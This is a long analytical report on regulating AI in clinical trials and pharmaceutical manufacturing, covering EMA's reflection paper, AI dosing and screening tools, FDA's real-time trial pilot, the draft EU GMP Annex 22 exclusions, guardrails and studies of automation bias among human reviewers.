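Here nothing cancels the model's average error. Suppose Alzheimer's patients on a useless drug worsen by five points on a cognitive scale, but the model predicts they would have worsened by seven without it. The trial would report a benefit of two points. If outcomes vary as much as Schuler and colleagues estimated, and 200 people take the drug, this false benefit would be statistically significant about 95% of the time. With 400 people, a significant result would be nearly certain, because a larger trial reduces random error but not the model's average error.

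The model could easily be wrong by that much if routine care had improved since doctors collected the training data, or if healthier people volunteered for the trial. Freezing the model beforehand stops a sponsor from trying several and keeping the most flattering one, but the frozen model could still be too pessimistic about every patient. Rules fixed in advance therefore can't replace randomisation, which protects against a wrong model.

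A sponsor can also combine a small placebo group with data from past patients. Schuler and colleagues write that such methods generally raise power but cannot strictly control the false-positive rate. In the Alzheimer's example, if half the control data came from the model, its error would shift the result by one point, half the model's full error.

Predicted controls can still be defended in a rare, fatal disease, where few patients exist and many would refuse a placebo. If the disease follows a very regular course and the drug has a large effect, an error of two points may not matter much. A regulator would need good evidence of that regularity. EMA's qualification of PROCOVA does not provide it, because the qualification covers only randomised trials with a real control group.

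### Freezing the model before the data

Under EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), an AI model that transforms, analyses or interprets trial data counts as part of the statistical analysis. The expectations are strictest for pivotal trials, the late-stage trials that provide the main evidence for approval:

- If the model affects something as important as the main endpoint, the sponsor first tests it on newly collected data from a representative population. Old data set aside at random would not be enough, because they share the habits and equipment of the period in which the training data arose.
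- The model must not keep learning during the trial. To change it, the sponsor has to go back to the regulator and amend the analysis plan.
- Before the sponsor closes the database and reveals who received which treatment, it freezes and documents every model and every step of data processing.
- If the sponsor makes an unplanned change after opening the data, EMA treats the results as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence.

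EMA also encourages sponsors to publish their models before a pivotal trial so that others can examine them. If EMA has not qualified a model and it could substantially affect patients or the approval decision, the agency may ask for its architecture, development logs and training data. The paper is less strict on pharmacovigilance, where a model that sorts reports of side effects may keep learning. Those reports arrive for years, and no single comparison depends on them the way a drug's approval depends on a pivotal trial.

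None of these rules requires a person to check each prediction. In a pivotal trial, an unplanned correction after the data are open would damage the evidence, even if the correction were right. This conflicts with the view that a named person must clear every output, under which experts should correct outputs they doubt. Fixed rules allow overrides only if the plan says who may make them and when, as with the two-point threshold for liver biopsies.

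EMA is preparing more detailed guidance on AI in clinical development. The work was still at the scoping and drafting stage when EMA met with industry in June (EMA, 2026). EMA planned to release a concept paper for public consultation first and aimed to complete the guidance in 2027. Companies wanted to know how regulators would grade risk and oversee models that adapt. Regulators and companies discussed the guidance again on 5 October, but according to ICT&health (2026), that meeting was a dialogue and introduced no binding requirements.

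Article 27E of the proposed Biotech Act could later introduce binding rules on AI in clinical trials. EMA's June minutes give no details of the duties it would create, so sponsors could not yet plan a trial around them.

### Dose escalation with a committee

Dosing is a harder case for fixed rules because a bad dose can injure someone before anyone analyses the data. EMA's reflection paper describes AI for data analysis in early trials as often low-risk, but names treatment assignment and dosing as uses that may pose a high risk to patients.

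For decades, trials have used statistical models to choose doses. In the first trial of a cancer drug, doctors commonly give a low dose to about three people, wait, and then decide whether the next group should receive more. A model can propose the next dose. It starts with assumptions about how toxicity rises with dose, updates them after each group, and picks the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target.

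The following invented example has three dose levels and a target of 25%, meaning that one patient in four would have a serious side effect. The model treats three descriptions of the drug as equally likely at the start:

| Possible drug | Risk at low dose | Risk at middle dose | Risk at high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Moderate | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Harsh | 25% | 45% | 65% |

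Three people take the low dose and none has a serious side effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "mild" rises from 33% to 43%, and that of "harsh" falls to 21%. The estimated risk at the middle dose, averaged over the three possibilities, is now 23%, so the model proposes the middle dose. Two of the next three people then have a serious side effect. The probability of "harsh" rises to 53%, and the estimated risk at the middle dose to 34%. The low dose, at 17%, is now closer to the target, so the model proposes returning to it.

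Every step follows rules that the statisticians wrote before the first patient arrived, but a safety committee of investigators and sponsor physicians usually makes the final choice of dose and may depart from the model's proposal. The model uses only a yes or no for each patient. The committee may know that one of the two side effects was an infection, or that a patient who counts as a "no" has worrying liver tests. It can also hold the dose steady while it waits for late side effects.

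This discretion does little harm, because an early trial of this kind looks for a tolerable dose and does not test whether the drug works. The sponsor can test that in a later randomised trial with a settled dose. The committee should still record each departure and its reasons, so that others can later tell whether the chosen dose came from the model, the side effects or the committee's general caution.

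### Doses proposed for one patient

CURATE.AI, from the National University of Singapore, proposes doses for one patient at a time, using only that patient's own doses and test results. Most AI models learn from large groups. The review *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer* explains that the system grew out of neural-network research but simplifies the dose-response relation to a quadratic curve.

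A simplified example shows how sensitive this method can be to a single measurement. A patient tries 60%, 80% and 100% of the standard dose, and a tumour marker in the blood falls by 4%, 10% and 8%. A quadratic curve through these points predicts the largest fall at 85% of the standard dose. If the last measurement had been a fall of 12%, the predicted best dose would have been 100%. Three points determine a quadratic exactly, so no data are left to check whether the curve is right. Later measurements help because the system recalculates the curve as they come in.

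The team tested the system in a pilot trial of capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug, in people with advanced solid tumours. The published protocol, *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, describes a two-centre trial without a comparison group. The main outcome was the share of participants for whom doctors could successfully apply the system, and one secondary outcome was whether doctors followed its recommendations. The system could recommend doses only within a safety range, according to the registry entry that Veeva reproduces.

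Clinicians accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses between August 2020 and September 2022, according to NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time*. EMJ's *AI Digital Twins Personalise Chemo Dosing, Reducing Drug Use by 20%* gives the count as 35 of 36 recommendations in ten patients. EMJ also writes that the lower doses kept their efficacy. A trial of ten people without a comparison group can't establish that, and NUS Medicine reports the 20% reduction in EMJ's title only for some of the patients.

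The acceptance rate shows that doctors were willing to use the system, which is useful to know before a larger trial, but it is little evidence that the doses were good. The safety range had already removed the proposals doctors would have been most likely to refuse, and many of the others may have been close to what they would have prescribed anyway. The pilot would have been more informative if each doctor had written down a dose before seeing the system's. The protocol presents the pilot as preparation for a randomised trial, which could compare tumour growth and side effects under the two ways of dosing.

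A system like this also doesn't clearly count as a frozen model. The rule (fit a quadratic curve, then choose the best dose within the range) can stay the same throughout a trial, but the curve changes with every blood test. EMA's paper rejects incremental learning in pivotal trials but doesn't discuss models that learn only from the patient they treat. A sponsor could reasonably argue that the procedure is frozen even though its output adapts, but would be wise to get EMA's agreement first.

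If a medicine's approved instructions refer to an AI tool for choosing the dose, EMA treats the tool as high-risk for patients and important to the approval. Prescribers need guidance that lets them judge the tool's advice critically, and a fall-back treatment in case the tool fails. The developer must also define which changes to the tool amount to a change in dosing, because EMA would have to evaluate those before they take effect.

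### Screening patients for enrolment

Sponsors already fix eligibility criteria in advance, so enrolment seems a natural place for automation, but much of the information needed to apply them is in doctors' free-text notes. RECTIFIER, a tool from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses a large language model to search those notes and compare each patient with the criteria.

Ozan Unlu and colleagues tested it in a blinded, randomised comparison within an ongoing heart failure trial, according to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the results:

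| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The difference in eligible patients is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in enrolment is less certain because it is based on 54 people, although it would pass a simple significance test. About 7% of eligible patients enrolled in each group, so the tool seems to have helped by finding more candidates in the time available.

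POZ calls RECTIFIER a prescreening tool because people also screened patients before declaring them eligible. That check protects patients from wrongful inclusion, which could expose someone with failing kidneys to an unsuitable drug. It offers less protection against wrongful exclusion if staff see only the candidates the tool passed. A sponsor could have staff read a random sample of the rejected records to estimate how many suitable patients the tool misses.

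Errors at this stage happen before randomisation, so they do not bias the comparison between drug and placebo, but they can change whom the results apply to. If a tool tends to miss people with sparse medical records, doctors may learn little from the trial about patients who rarely see a doctor. That problem existed long before AI, but a hospital group that uses one tool for all its trials would repeat it in each of them.

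### FDA's real-time trials

In April 2026, FDA announced two cancer trials in which it receives safety signals and endpoints while the trials are under way. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer. Officials linked the project closely to AI, which could give the impression that a model was running the trials.

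FDA met with each company to agree on the criteria for reporting a signal. Both trials use a platform from Paradigm Health that extracts data from the hospitals and flags the endpoints named in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Clinical Trial Pilot* (2026). Radiologists still read the scans. In an example from Commissioner Marty Makary, quoted by RAPS, a tumour shrinks, the radiologists report its new size, and FDA's staff can see the result. The agency monitors high-level signals and does not collect all the data on each patient, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention any decision made by AI, and nothing in these accounts suggests that software chooses doses, stops a trial or judges whether a drug works.

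FDA received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, which showed that the data can be transmitted. Amgen was still choosing its final sites at the time. The agency also asked for comments on a wider pilot and on how AI could improve decisions in early trials. It planned to choose participants in August. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, reports no results from the pilot on a page updated on 10 November.

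Faster data make rules fixed in advance more important. If a sponsor tests for a benefit at five evenly spaced points during a trial and stops the first time the result passes the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. With continuous data, the sponsor could test far more often. Statisticians can correct for repeated tests by setting a stricter threshold for each one, but they have to do so before the first test. The problem is smaller in early trials like these two, which mainly guide further research. It would be larger if FDA extended real-time reporting to all phases, as Makary said he wanted.

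### Harm that nobody foresaw

A rule covers only what its writers anticipated. If the plan for the liver medicine tells investigators to watch for liver damage but the drug causes heart attacks, following the plan will not protect participants from them. This is a serious objection to replacing judgment with rules, and trials have had a way to deal with it since long before AI.

Large trials often have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of physicians and statisticians with no stake in the result. The committee reviews the data as they accumulate and can, if necessary, see which group received which treatment, while the sponsor's team and the investigators remain blinded. It can recommend that the sponsor change or stop the trial. In December 2006, Pfizer ended a trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 people after the committee found 82 deaths in the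 group taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Torcetrapib had raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, as intended, so a model that judged patients by HDL alone would not have detected the harm.

The committee can use its judgment without undoing the benefit of fixed rules. Stopping a trial early for benefit can make a useless drug look effective, because interim results may look good by chance, but stopping for harm can't. Committees therefore follow thresholds set in advance when they consider stopping for benefit, and have more freedom when they suspect harm. Their role is also kept separate from the analysis, so members who have seen the results by treatment group may not rewrite the analysis plan or retrain the model.

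A monitoring committee is a weaker safeguard for AI dosing because it may meet only every few months and looks mainly at groups. Between meetings, the investigator has to be free to reduce or stop an individual participant's dose. The sponsor can still keep the comparison fair by analysing each participant in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

The investigator may see only a few patients and miss a pattern. If an algorithm slightly overdosed everyone with weak kidneys, each case might look like bad luck. The committee could find the pattern only if its reports listed the dose the algorithm proposed, the dose the patient received and the patient's kidney function. Sponsors would have to plan for those reports from the start, along with the doses patients would receive if the committee recommended switching the algorithm off.

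## The view that some models should be kept out of critical decisions

The draft of Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide, written by inspectors, proposes keeping whole classes of model out of critical GMP applications, however well a company tests them and whoever checks the output. In principle, a company could instead be allowed to use any kind of model if it had a good enough reviewer, test or rule fixed in advance.

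### What the draft rules out

The exclusions are in the opening section of the draft, on which PIC/S and the European Commission both consulted. Companies should not use any of these in critical GMP applications:

- dynamic models, which learn continuously and automatically during use
- models with a probabilistic output, which might respond differently to identical inputs
- generative AI, including large language models

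"Probabilistic" here describes a model that can give different outputs for the same input. A vial camera that reports a 93% probability of a defect still counts as deterministic if the same image always produces 93%. The ban on dynamic models also leaves room for retraining. In an article on the Danish Medicines Agency's views, ISPE describes a static model as one that changes only when someone deliberately retrains it. A company could therefore retrain its camera every year, as long as it assessed and retested each new version before using it.

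Adding a human reviewer doesn't lift any of these exclusions. The draft accepts a human-in-the-loop for generative AI only in non-critical work, where qualified and trained staff remain responsible for making sure the output is suitable. The clauses on reviewing the output of less thoroughly tested models apply only to models within the draft's scope, which are static and deterministic.

The draft is stricter than FDA's condition for Purolea, which would let the firm use AI agents again if its quality unit cleared their output. If writing a master production record counts as a critical application, the draft would not let a European manufacturer use a language model to write one at all.

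It's hard to tell which applications count as critical, because the definition depends on "direct impact", a phrase that ISPE (2025) complained in its consultation response the draft doesn't explain. Suppose a language model writes the record explaining why a batch of the liver medicine went outside its limits. The model has no part in making the medicine, but the Qualified Person relies on the record when deciding whether to certify the batch. An inspector could call that a direct impact on data integrity, while the company could argue that the impact is indirect because a person makes the decision. ISPE expects companies to read the phrase too cautiously and put off using AI.

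Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft doesn't mention agents either. An agent built on a language model would still be excluded, because it is generative.

The final wording will matter beyond Europe. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from IFPMA, the international federation of research-based drug companies, notes that the EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt the text through PIC/S.

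### Tests that stop describing the model

The case for exclusion starts from the fact that test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose the vial camera kept learning and treated every vial it accepted as an example of a good one. If it missed a hairline crack, it would learn to treat hairline cracks as normal and then miss more of them. By June, the results of a test in March might no longer show how well the camera detects cracks.

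Even a language model that doesn't learn during use can change if it runs on a vendor's servers, as many manufacturers' models would. According to Drapeau, the vendor can decide when to change the model's parameters, the standing instructions sent with every request, the safety filters and the infrastructure. The manufacturer can't reassess a change it doesn't know about. This is a strong argument against hosted models whose versions the customer can't control, but a much weaker one against a model that the manufacturer runs on its own computers and doesn't change.

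### Errors in good prose

Confidence scores can identify doubtful vials for a person to inspect, but they are much less useful with a language model. The model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, and a false sentence may consist of very likely words. Drapeau concludes that an "undecided" flag depends on the ability that is in doubt, since the system would have to detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

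Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. A plausible but false explanation could be worse than none, because it gives the reader unjustified confidence.

The reviewer therefore gets a polished document with few signs of where it might be wrong. IFPMA opposes the draft's restrictions but concedes much of this. It sees an inherent risk that human oversight will erode, and suspects that automation bias may be more common with language models because their output seems human. It proposes training reviewers and making their responsibility clear, but offers no evidence that either works.

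### Test cases the model may have seen

Developers train large language models on huge collections of text that their customers can't inspect. A manufacturer that tests such a model on old investigations can't easily show that those cases, or very similar ones, weren't in the training data.

Suppose a company tests a model on 300 past investigations, and 100 of them closely resemble published cases in the training data. The model finds the right cause in 95% of those 100 cases and 70% of the other 200. Its overall score is (95 + 140) / 300, or about 78%. If the company's own investigators are right 75% of the time, the model passes the test, even though it would do worse than them on new problems.

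Drapeau goes too far in calling independence unprovable for this reason. The draft lets a company collect its test data after training has ended, and a fault that occurred in October can't be in the training data of a model whose developer stopped training it in June. The company needs to know when training ended, and nobody may update the model in the meantime. Even then, a plant with 20 suitable investigations a month would need 15 months to collect 300, and by then the vendor may have withdrawn that version.

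So the problem of independence is mostly another form of the problem of changing versions. A company can solve it slowly if it controls the model version, but otherwise may never solve it.

### Expectations in place of exclusions

Industry bodies mostly argue that a model's risk depends on what a company uses it for. EFPIA (2024), the European association of research-based drug companies, took this position ten months before the draft appeared, writing that companies can already assess and reduce the risks of AI under existing GMP frameworks.

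In its response, ISPE asks the drafters to replace the exclusions with expectations, so that companies can use dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if they evaluate them rigorously and justify the use. ISPE also objects to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, and recommends a graduated scheme like FDA's. It cites the ICH guideline on quality risk management, Q9(R1), but the sentence it quotes is about how formal a risk assessment should be, so it supports the objection only loosely. ISPE also cites a better precedent, an ICH document that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

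Drapeau gives an example of how the evidence needed to support a model depends on its use. A model could find and summarise closed investigations that might be related to a new fault, for a person to consider. Using the same model to identify the probable cause from those records would require far more evidence.

But how a company uses a model mainly determines how serious an error would be. How often errors happen also depends on the model, and if nobody can measure that, even a careful grading of the use leaves part of the risk unknown. Industry therefore also needs to show that companies can test models with variable output.

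They can, at least for some tasks. GMP has long accepted biological tests whose results vary from run to run, because laboratories know how much they vary and set limits accordingly. For a language model, a company could run 300 new cases and count the serious errors. If it finds none, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of a clean result would be

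0.99^300 ≈ 5%

The calculation works even if the model would word its answers differently on another run, but it assumes that later cases resemble the test cases and that the system stays the same.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error in a page of text. ISPE argues that the usual measures for classifiers don't apply to generated output, and proposes others, including the Brier score, relevance, coherence and measures of uncertainty. The Brier score is the average of

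(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a model states a cause for each of ten faults and claims to be 90% sure every time. If nine are right, the score is 0.09. If only five are right, it is 0.41, and the higher figure shows that the model was overconfident.

This measure is useful for questions with a known answer. Measures of relevance and coherence are less helpful, because a record can be relevant and coherent even when it identifies the wrong machine as the cause of a problem. Supporters of exclusion were worried about roughly this kind of error.

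ISPE also thinks the draft is too prescriptive about checking every output when a company has tested a model less thoroughly. It prefers automated monitoring that flags anomalies for experts to review. ISPE is therefore asking for harder-to-test models to be allowed in critical work and for less routine review. These requests are compatible only if the tests are good enough.

For models that keep learning, IFPMA suggests a tool that regulators already use for other changes, in which the company and the regulator agree in advance what kind of change the company will make and what performance the updated version must reach. If the company checks each update before it goes live, it is effectively using a series of static models, which the draft's rules on change control could probably accommodate. The remaining dispute is about updates that go live before anyone has tested them.

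### Repeatable and wrong

The draft's requirement for deterministic output is the easiest part to criticise, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a similar case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

A European client of Bhandari's had built an AI tool to classify deviations, meaning departures from the approved process or limits. The tool read the incident description, asked a few questions and proposed a risk level, which the quality team then approved. Each rating looked reasonable on its own, but when Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low risk.

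The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but the other site did packaging. It relied on familiar words such as "sterile" and rated deviations low or medium when those words were missing, including some that should have been rated high. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

Bhandari doesn't say what kind of model it was, but it makes little difference. Getting the same answer from a second run on the same incident would only have made the tool look more trustworthy. A test on packaging incidents would have helped, as would a check that the incoming reports resembled the training data.

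A company can also make a language model far more repeatable. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The under-fill was caused by a blocked…" and assigns a probability of 60% to "nozzle", 30% to "filter" and 10% to "valve". If the software draws the next word at random using these probabilities, repeated runs will differ. If it always takes the most probable word, it will write "nozzle" every time. If the actual cause was a blocked filter, the random version is wrong in 70% of runs and the repeatable version is wrong in all of them.

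Small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can still change a model's choice when two options are nearly tied, so full repeatability also requires control of the hardware and software. A company running its own frozen model could control both, and such a model would arguably meet the draft's definitions of static and deterministic. Yet the draft excludes language models by name, and introduces the exclusion with the words "Following the above", as if it followed from those definitions. Variable output can't be the whole reason for the exclusion, which must also rest on the arguments about fluent errors and unknown training data.

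Identical inputs are also rare. Two investigators will describe the same fault in different words, and a repeatable model may treat the two descriptions differently. Similarly, AIM-NASH's scores could change when the same slide was scanned again.

Determinism does have two practical benefits. After a complaint, an investigator can rerun the model and see exactly what it produced on the day. Unauthorised changes are also easier to detect, because a company can keep a fixed set of inputs with recorded outputs, and a single mismatch shows that something has changed. If a model's output normally varies, the company has to look for a shift in the error rate instead. It would need more than 400 cases from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%.

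These are good reasons to prefer a deterministic model where one can do the job, but weaker reasons to forbid every other kind, since a company could log outputs and run larger tests.

### What happened after the consultation

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. On 4 February 2026, regulators met several industry associations, which asked for more flexibility, including the option to use language models in critical GMP applications under a robust risk-based framework. According to the notes published by EMA, the regulators replied that they were there to listen and currently had no position on these points. They agreed to pass the comments on to the people revising the annex.

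EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the web page for a workshop on the annex, reported that the consultation had suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. The agency was still considering how to respond. Experts presented their views in an open session on 30 June, and the drafting group reviewed them in a closed session on 1 July.

In February, the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but EMA's minutes of a June meeting give early 2027.

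Most likely, these are two steps. The inspectors send their text to the Commission in the fourth quarter, the target that Drapeau also reports, and the Commission publishes it some weeks or months later. If so, publication is slightly later than the February forecast. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft.

The timetable could slip further. At the June meeting, officials also decided to discuss how to align Annex 22 with planned general guidance on good machine-learning practice. If the drafters allow language models in critical work, they will have to write rules that aren't in the consultation draft. EMA hasn't said whether it would consult again in that case.

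### Guardrails

The workshop was largely about guardrails, which are automatic checks on what goes into a model and what comes out. EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and what should happen when one fails. It also asked what evidence would justify relying on them, how they could remain effective as the underlying model changes, and what form of human oversight would still be necessary with guardrails in place.

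Guardrails for the language model that writes up deviations at the liver medicine's plant could compare every number in a draft with the batch record, check that every cited document exists, and refuse reports from a site where nobody has tested the model. Ordinary software can do all of this with rules that people can read.

Such checks catch some errors much better than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. In 40 of them a fact doesn't match the records, and in the other 10 the facts are right but the draft gives the wrong cause. If the checks catch 38 of the 40 mismatches and none of the wrong causes, 12 bad drafts remain, and the error rate falls from 5% to a little over 1%. But 10 of those 12 contain errors of reasoning, which a reviewer can find only by thinking through the investigation again.

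A company could try to catch a language model's errors by having a second language model criticise its output, but both may miss the same errors, particularly if their developers trained them on similar text. A guardrail that prevents a harmful decision is also arguably a critical application itself, so the company would need permission to use the second model to justify using the first.

Guardrails may also run on the vendor's servers. EMA asked how a manufacturer could then audit them and learn about changes, so the version problem applies to the guardrails as well as the model.

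Drapeau doubts that regulators would spend two days on guardrails for a technology they had no intention of reconsidering, though he says this is his own reading. His guess is reasonable, but an agency that wanted better reasons for keeping the ban might ask the same questions.

### Decisions that might stay closed

EMA asked whether there are classes of critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. It also asked whether making generative AI safe could require such disproportionate effort that companies shouldn't use it for certain critical functions.

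EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry nominees as discussion leads for every topic. EFPIA's nominees had adaptive and probabilistic models, human oversight and the limits of risk reduction. ISPE's had validation, and those of the Parenteral Drug Association (PDA), a professional society for makers of injectable medicines, had technical reliability and cybersecurity. EMA also invited academics and regulators, and asked the leads to report disagreements among the experts. Even so, a trade association is unlikely to argue for restricting its members' options. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but there is no sign that it had been published by the end of November, so it's unclear how the drafting group weighed the answers.

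The question about effort may be easier to settle than the one about absolute limits. If an investigator needs six hours to write up a deviation, and properly checking a generated draft takes five and a half, the manufacturer loses little by doing without the model. If checking takes one hour, a ban adds five hours of work per deviation, and the company should be able to show with past cases that one hour is enough.

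The most useful test for setting absolute limits is probably whether anything independent of the model would reveal a mistake before the medicine reaches patients. A wrong fill volume can show up in the batch sample. But if a model wrongly attributes contamination to a laboratory mistake, the company may release the batch and stop looking for the real source, and a sample test could easily miss a few contaminated vials. The case for keeping language models out is strongest for decisions like the latter, at least until someone can measure how often the models get the cause wrong. It is much weaker for finding old records that an investigator will read anyway.

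## Whether reviewers catch a model's errors and improve on its decisions

A person who reviews a model's output can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose the model is wrong in a share e of cases, the reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers, and the reviewer spoils a share f of its right ones. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The error rate after review is lower than e only if c / f is greater than (1 − e) / e. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. A reviewer who corrects half of that model's errors still makes the results worse if they also make more than about 0.5% of its right answers wrong.

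The calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which is roughly right for a biopsy score but not for a vial. Rejecting a good vial of the liver medicine wastes one vial, while accepting one with glass in it can injure a patient. If accepting a contaminated vial is 100 times as bad as rejecting a good one, a reviewer of the 1% model is worth having, ignoring wages, as long as c is at least about as large as f.

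### Experiments with wrong advice

To find out how often people catch a model's errors, researchers give them advice that is sometimes wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

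| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues registered a randomised trial of physicians using a language model (*Trust or Verify?*, 2025), and its results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included training in critically evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

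Physicians offered error-free advice from the model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was presumably about 28 points. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

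Pathologists did better in an experiment that used a real model's own mistakes. For *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with the model's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

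An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been right without the model followed its wrong advice. In 29, the model's advice corrected a pathologist who had been wrong.

That 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including many in which the model was right. If, for example, the model was on the wrong side of 25% in a quarter of all assisted estimates, the pathologists made a new error by following it in at least 27% of those cases. The countdown didn't make these errors more common, but it increased their average size from 19 percentage points to 28.

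In a further analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, described the final estimates as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × model's estimate

Pathologists gave the model's estimate a weight of about 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Suppose a pathologist would estimate 20% alone and the model estimates 40%. At the overall weight of 0.44, the pathologist's final estimate is about 29%, which is less than halfway to the model's estimate but still crosses the threshold. More experienced pathologists gave the model less weight.

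An even split can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. The pathologists' average error fell with the model's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Some older evidence comes from ordinary practice, where electrocardiogram machines often print a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the machines' wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. They did much better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment. It probably helped that a doctor who can read the tracing can check the diagnosis on the spot.

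### Errors the advice caused

Reviewers would have made some of these mistakes even without the model's advice. A reviewer who can't recognise an error needs more knowledge of the subject, while one who would have recognised it alone needs a better way of working with the model.

Inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues misjudged about 80% of the images for which the AI made a wrong suggestion. The study had no comparison with reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so it can't show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. If the radiologists would have misjudged 40% of the same images on their own, the suggestions caused half of the errors. If the images were difficult enough that they would have misjudged more than 40%, the suggestions caused fewer.

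The physicians' trial has a similar gap, since its control group saw correct advice. The 14-point difference between good and flawed advice therefore partly reflects the benefit of good advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement for a talk, describes the control group as unassisted, which would make the whole difference look like harm from flawed advice.

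A trial by Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' accuracy with and without a model. On their own, clinicians were right about three diagnoses 73.0% of the time, McKnight's Senior Living reports. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, with a deliberately biased one. Clinicians with the biased model were therefore wrong in about 38% of cases, compared with 27% unaided. The 11-point difference is the net effect of the advice, so clinicians would probably have made most of these errors anyway.

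In another simulated diagnostic study, of 223 health professionals, incorrect advice also reduced accuracy below the unaided level, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Rosbach and colleagues instead compared each pathologist's assisted answer with the same person's earlier answer. This should identify individual errors that the advice caused, but people also change their minds for no particular reason. Some of the 38 pathologists' reversals might have occurred without the advice, and a control group that estimated the same images again without the model would have shown how many.

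### Compared with whom?

If the law requires a person to decide, regulators want to know whether the model helps that person. If they are considering whether to require review of a model that already performs well, they need to know whether the person improves on the model. The answers to these two questions can differ within the same experiment.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much the scores vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

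People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). They did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The average conceals an important split:

- When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).
- When the AI alone was better, adding people lowered its performance (g = −0.54).

The losses may be a little exaggerated. In a small experiment, whichever scores higher alone, the human or the model, has probably been a bit lucky, and the combination is compared with that inflated score. The results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

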